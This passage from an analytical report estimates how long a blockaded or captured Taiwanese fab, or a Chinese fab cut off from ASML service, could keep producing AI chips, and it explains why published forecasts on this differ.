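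Process materials could run out even sooner. By the earlier estimates, bulk acids would last at most four weeks without local supply, helium six and photoresist 12. In 2026, Taiwan had no national helium stockpile, and its chipmakers, which had enough for a few weeks, were starting to face shortages by the third week of the Iran war, according to Tom's Hardware. They kept their fabs running by finding helium elsewhere, which a blockade would prevent.

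The gas shortage was also much milder than a blockade would be. Simorre (2026) calculates in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* that Qatar supplied 33.7 percent of Taiwan's LNG in 2025 and Australia 33.5 percent. Closing the strait cut off about a third of the supply, and Taiwan could bid for more from other exporters.

The fab could start fewer wafers and save its materials for AI chips. The Daily Herald reported that Bloomberg's economists expected a long helium shortage to push chipmakers to favor AI chips anyway, because they earn more. If the fab started half the usual number of wafers, a 12-week supply of photoresist would last almost six months. The range ends at five months because oil ran out at about that point in the war games.

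In a total blockade, the resident engineers would make little difference, because power and materials would run out before most tools needed their help. They would matter much more if the blockading navy let fuel and chemicals through but stopped machine parts. Droplet generators would then again be among the first parts to limit output. If each lasts three months and the fab has ten spares, output begins to fall after about two months and halves after a little more than three. If each lasts six months, output begins to fall after about four months and halves after about six and a half. Rebuilding generators on site would give the fab longer, and the engineers are the people most likely to manage it.

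### Which inputs are sourced

Most of the numbers that determine these ranges are judgments, because fabs don't publish their stocks or the lives of their parts.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of EUV photoresist and mask blanks | Mostly Japanese | Sourced: Gilli and colleagues |
| Taiwan's fuel under blockade | Gas 10 days, coal 7 weeks, oil 20 weeks | Sourced: war games quoted in The Strategist |
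| Chinese yields on large AI chips | 40% at 7 nm, 20% at 5 nm | Sourced, but from press reports and one cited estimate |
| Exposures per scanner | 1.2 million a year | Half of a published theoretical limit; the half is judgment |
| Size of each fab and its spare scanners | 20,000 wafers a month, 3 or 4 spare scanners | Judgment |
| Stocks of photoresist, helium and acids | Several days to 12 weeks | Judgment |
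| Life of droplet generators and laser chambers | 3–6 months and 8.5 months | Judgment |
| Local engineers who leave a captured fab | Half | Judgment |
| Rise in defect density after a cut-off | By half in the early case | Judgment |

Better information about a few of these would narrow the ranges considerably. For a captured fab, the most useful thing to know would be the stock of EUV photoresist. For a Chinese line, it would be the number of laser chambers in Chinese warehouses and local companies' capacity to make more.

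### Forecasts for a seized fab

In the 2022 CNN interview, former TSMC chairman Mark Liu also said that an invasion would leave the company's fabs "not operable" (Fortune, 2022). The foreign supplies he listed were materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software, according to NBC Bay Area.

Liu's list of dependencies is sound, and it includes photoresist and droplet generators, the items most likely to stop a captured fab. But losing access to them wouldn't stop it on the first day. Liu didn't say how soon the fab would become "not operable", and the phrase could describe a fab that can't run as a business but can still finish some wafers. He also had a good reason to make TSMC look worthless to an invader. His remark fits the estimate for a captured fab if it refers to the months after an invasion, but it doesn't rule out a last large batch of AI chips.

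Taiwan's National Security Bureau, then led by Chen Ming-tong, took a similar view. It saw no need to destroy TSMC's fabs because China couldn't keep making leading-edge chips in them without foreign equipment and very pure materials, Tom's Hardware reports. This argument is about developing and sustaining production, so it gives little indication of what would happen to the wafers already in the fab.

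Bloomberg's anonymous sources said EUV scanners "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, which is the closest any source came to giving a time. "Quickly" could mean anything from days to months, though a scanner whose droplet generator and collector are in good condition would probably last more than a few days.

### Forecasts for Chinese fabs

ChinaTalk doesn't name the experts who expect advanced tools in China to be inoperable within a year, or explain how they reached that figure. The laser-chamber calculation gives almost the same answer, eleven and a half months, but only if the line begins with three months' stock, gets no chambers from Chinese suppliers and takes none from other fabs. A year is therefore a reasonable worst case for scanners, but too pessimistic for etching and deposition tools, which Chinese companies can partly replace.

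McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China "likely could not continue to operate" its deep ultraviolet scanners without ASML's service. Later in the testimony, McGuire made the weaker claim that service restrictions would probably degrade China's advanced production. McGuire gave no timeline for either claim and did not say which parts would fail. The weaker claim is well supported, since both yield and the number of working scanners would almost certainly fall. The stronger claim could hold for the fleet as a whole but not for the AI line, whose 25 scanners could run for years on parts from the other 318.

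CNAS expects the immersion fleet to be "significantly" degraded after a year. This forecast is easier to defend than the one ChinaTalk reports, because losing a third of the scanners would count as significant degradation. But the CNAS forecast is based only on the six-month maintenance interval discussed earlier.

In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's service licenses lapse at the end of that year, and that some scanners in China might be unable to run in 2025 as a result (Quartz). ASML kept servicing scanners in advanced Chinese fabs, so the fact that they kept running doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

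A Chinese commentator named Zhang, whom Asia Times quoted in April 2026, said that tools without their makers' service would suffer a "chronic death", but also expected China's chip industry to become more independent over time. A slow decline fits a 7 nm line that loses yield first and scanners later. Khan and Flynn (2020), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, thought China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced fabs if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all denied it equipment. Only the United States has come close to doing so, and the paper's forecast covers sales of new tools as well as the upkeep of old ones.

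### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasters answering different questions.

| Forecast | Support lost | Machines | Meaning of failure | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, in NBC Bay Area | Everything from abroad | TSMC's fabs | Not operable | None |
| Bloomberg's sources, in TechCentral | ASML's parts | EUV scanners | Machines stop | "Quickly" |
| Experts cited by ChinaTalk | ASML and Tokyo Electron | Advanced tools in China | All inoperable | Within a year |
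| McGuire | ASML's service | Immersion and other deep ultraviolet scanners in China | China can't keep running them | None |
| CNAS | ASML's maintenance | Immersion scanners in China | Significant decline | A year |
| War games, in The Strategist | All imports to Taiwan | Taiwan's power plants | Each fuel runs out | 10 days to 20 weeks |

The largest gap between estimates comes from how completely the fab is cut off. A blockaded fab may stop within weeks for lack of power or acid, while a Chinese fab that has lost every toolmaker can still buy both. That gap narrows if blockaded fabs get priority for whatever power is left. Forecasts for a blockade also differ. An adviser to a Taiwanese lawmaker told Domino Theory that Taiwan couldn't survive a month, while an expert quoted in the same article expected its energy reserves to last at least 40 days. Neither forecast was about fabs.

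The generation of chip is the next most important factor, because immersion scanners wear out more slowly than EUV scanners and China has hundreds of immersion scanners to take parts from. In China, a 5 nm line would fail sooner than a 7 nm line even if both lost the same number of scanners, because its yield is already lower.

The date of failure can also shift by years depending on how failure is defined. Suppose a 7 nm line's output of working AI chips falls by 5 percent every month. After a year, the line would be significantly degraded, with output at 54 percent of its original level. Output would take 45 months to fall below a tenth of that level, and some of the line's scanners would still be running then. This would match CNAS's account but contradict the experts cited by ChinaTalk.
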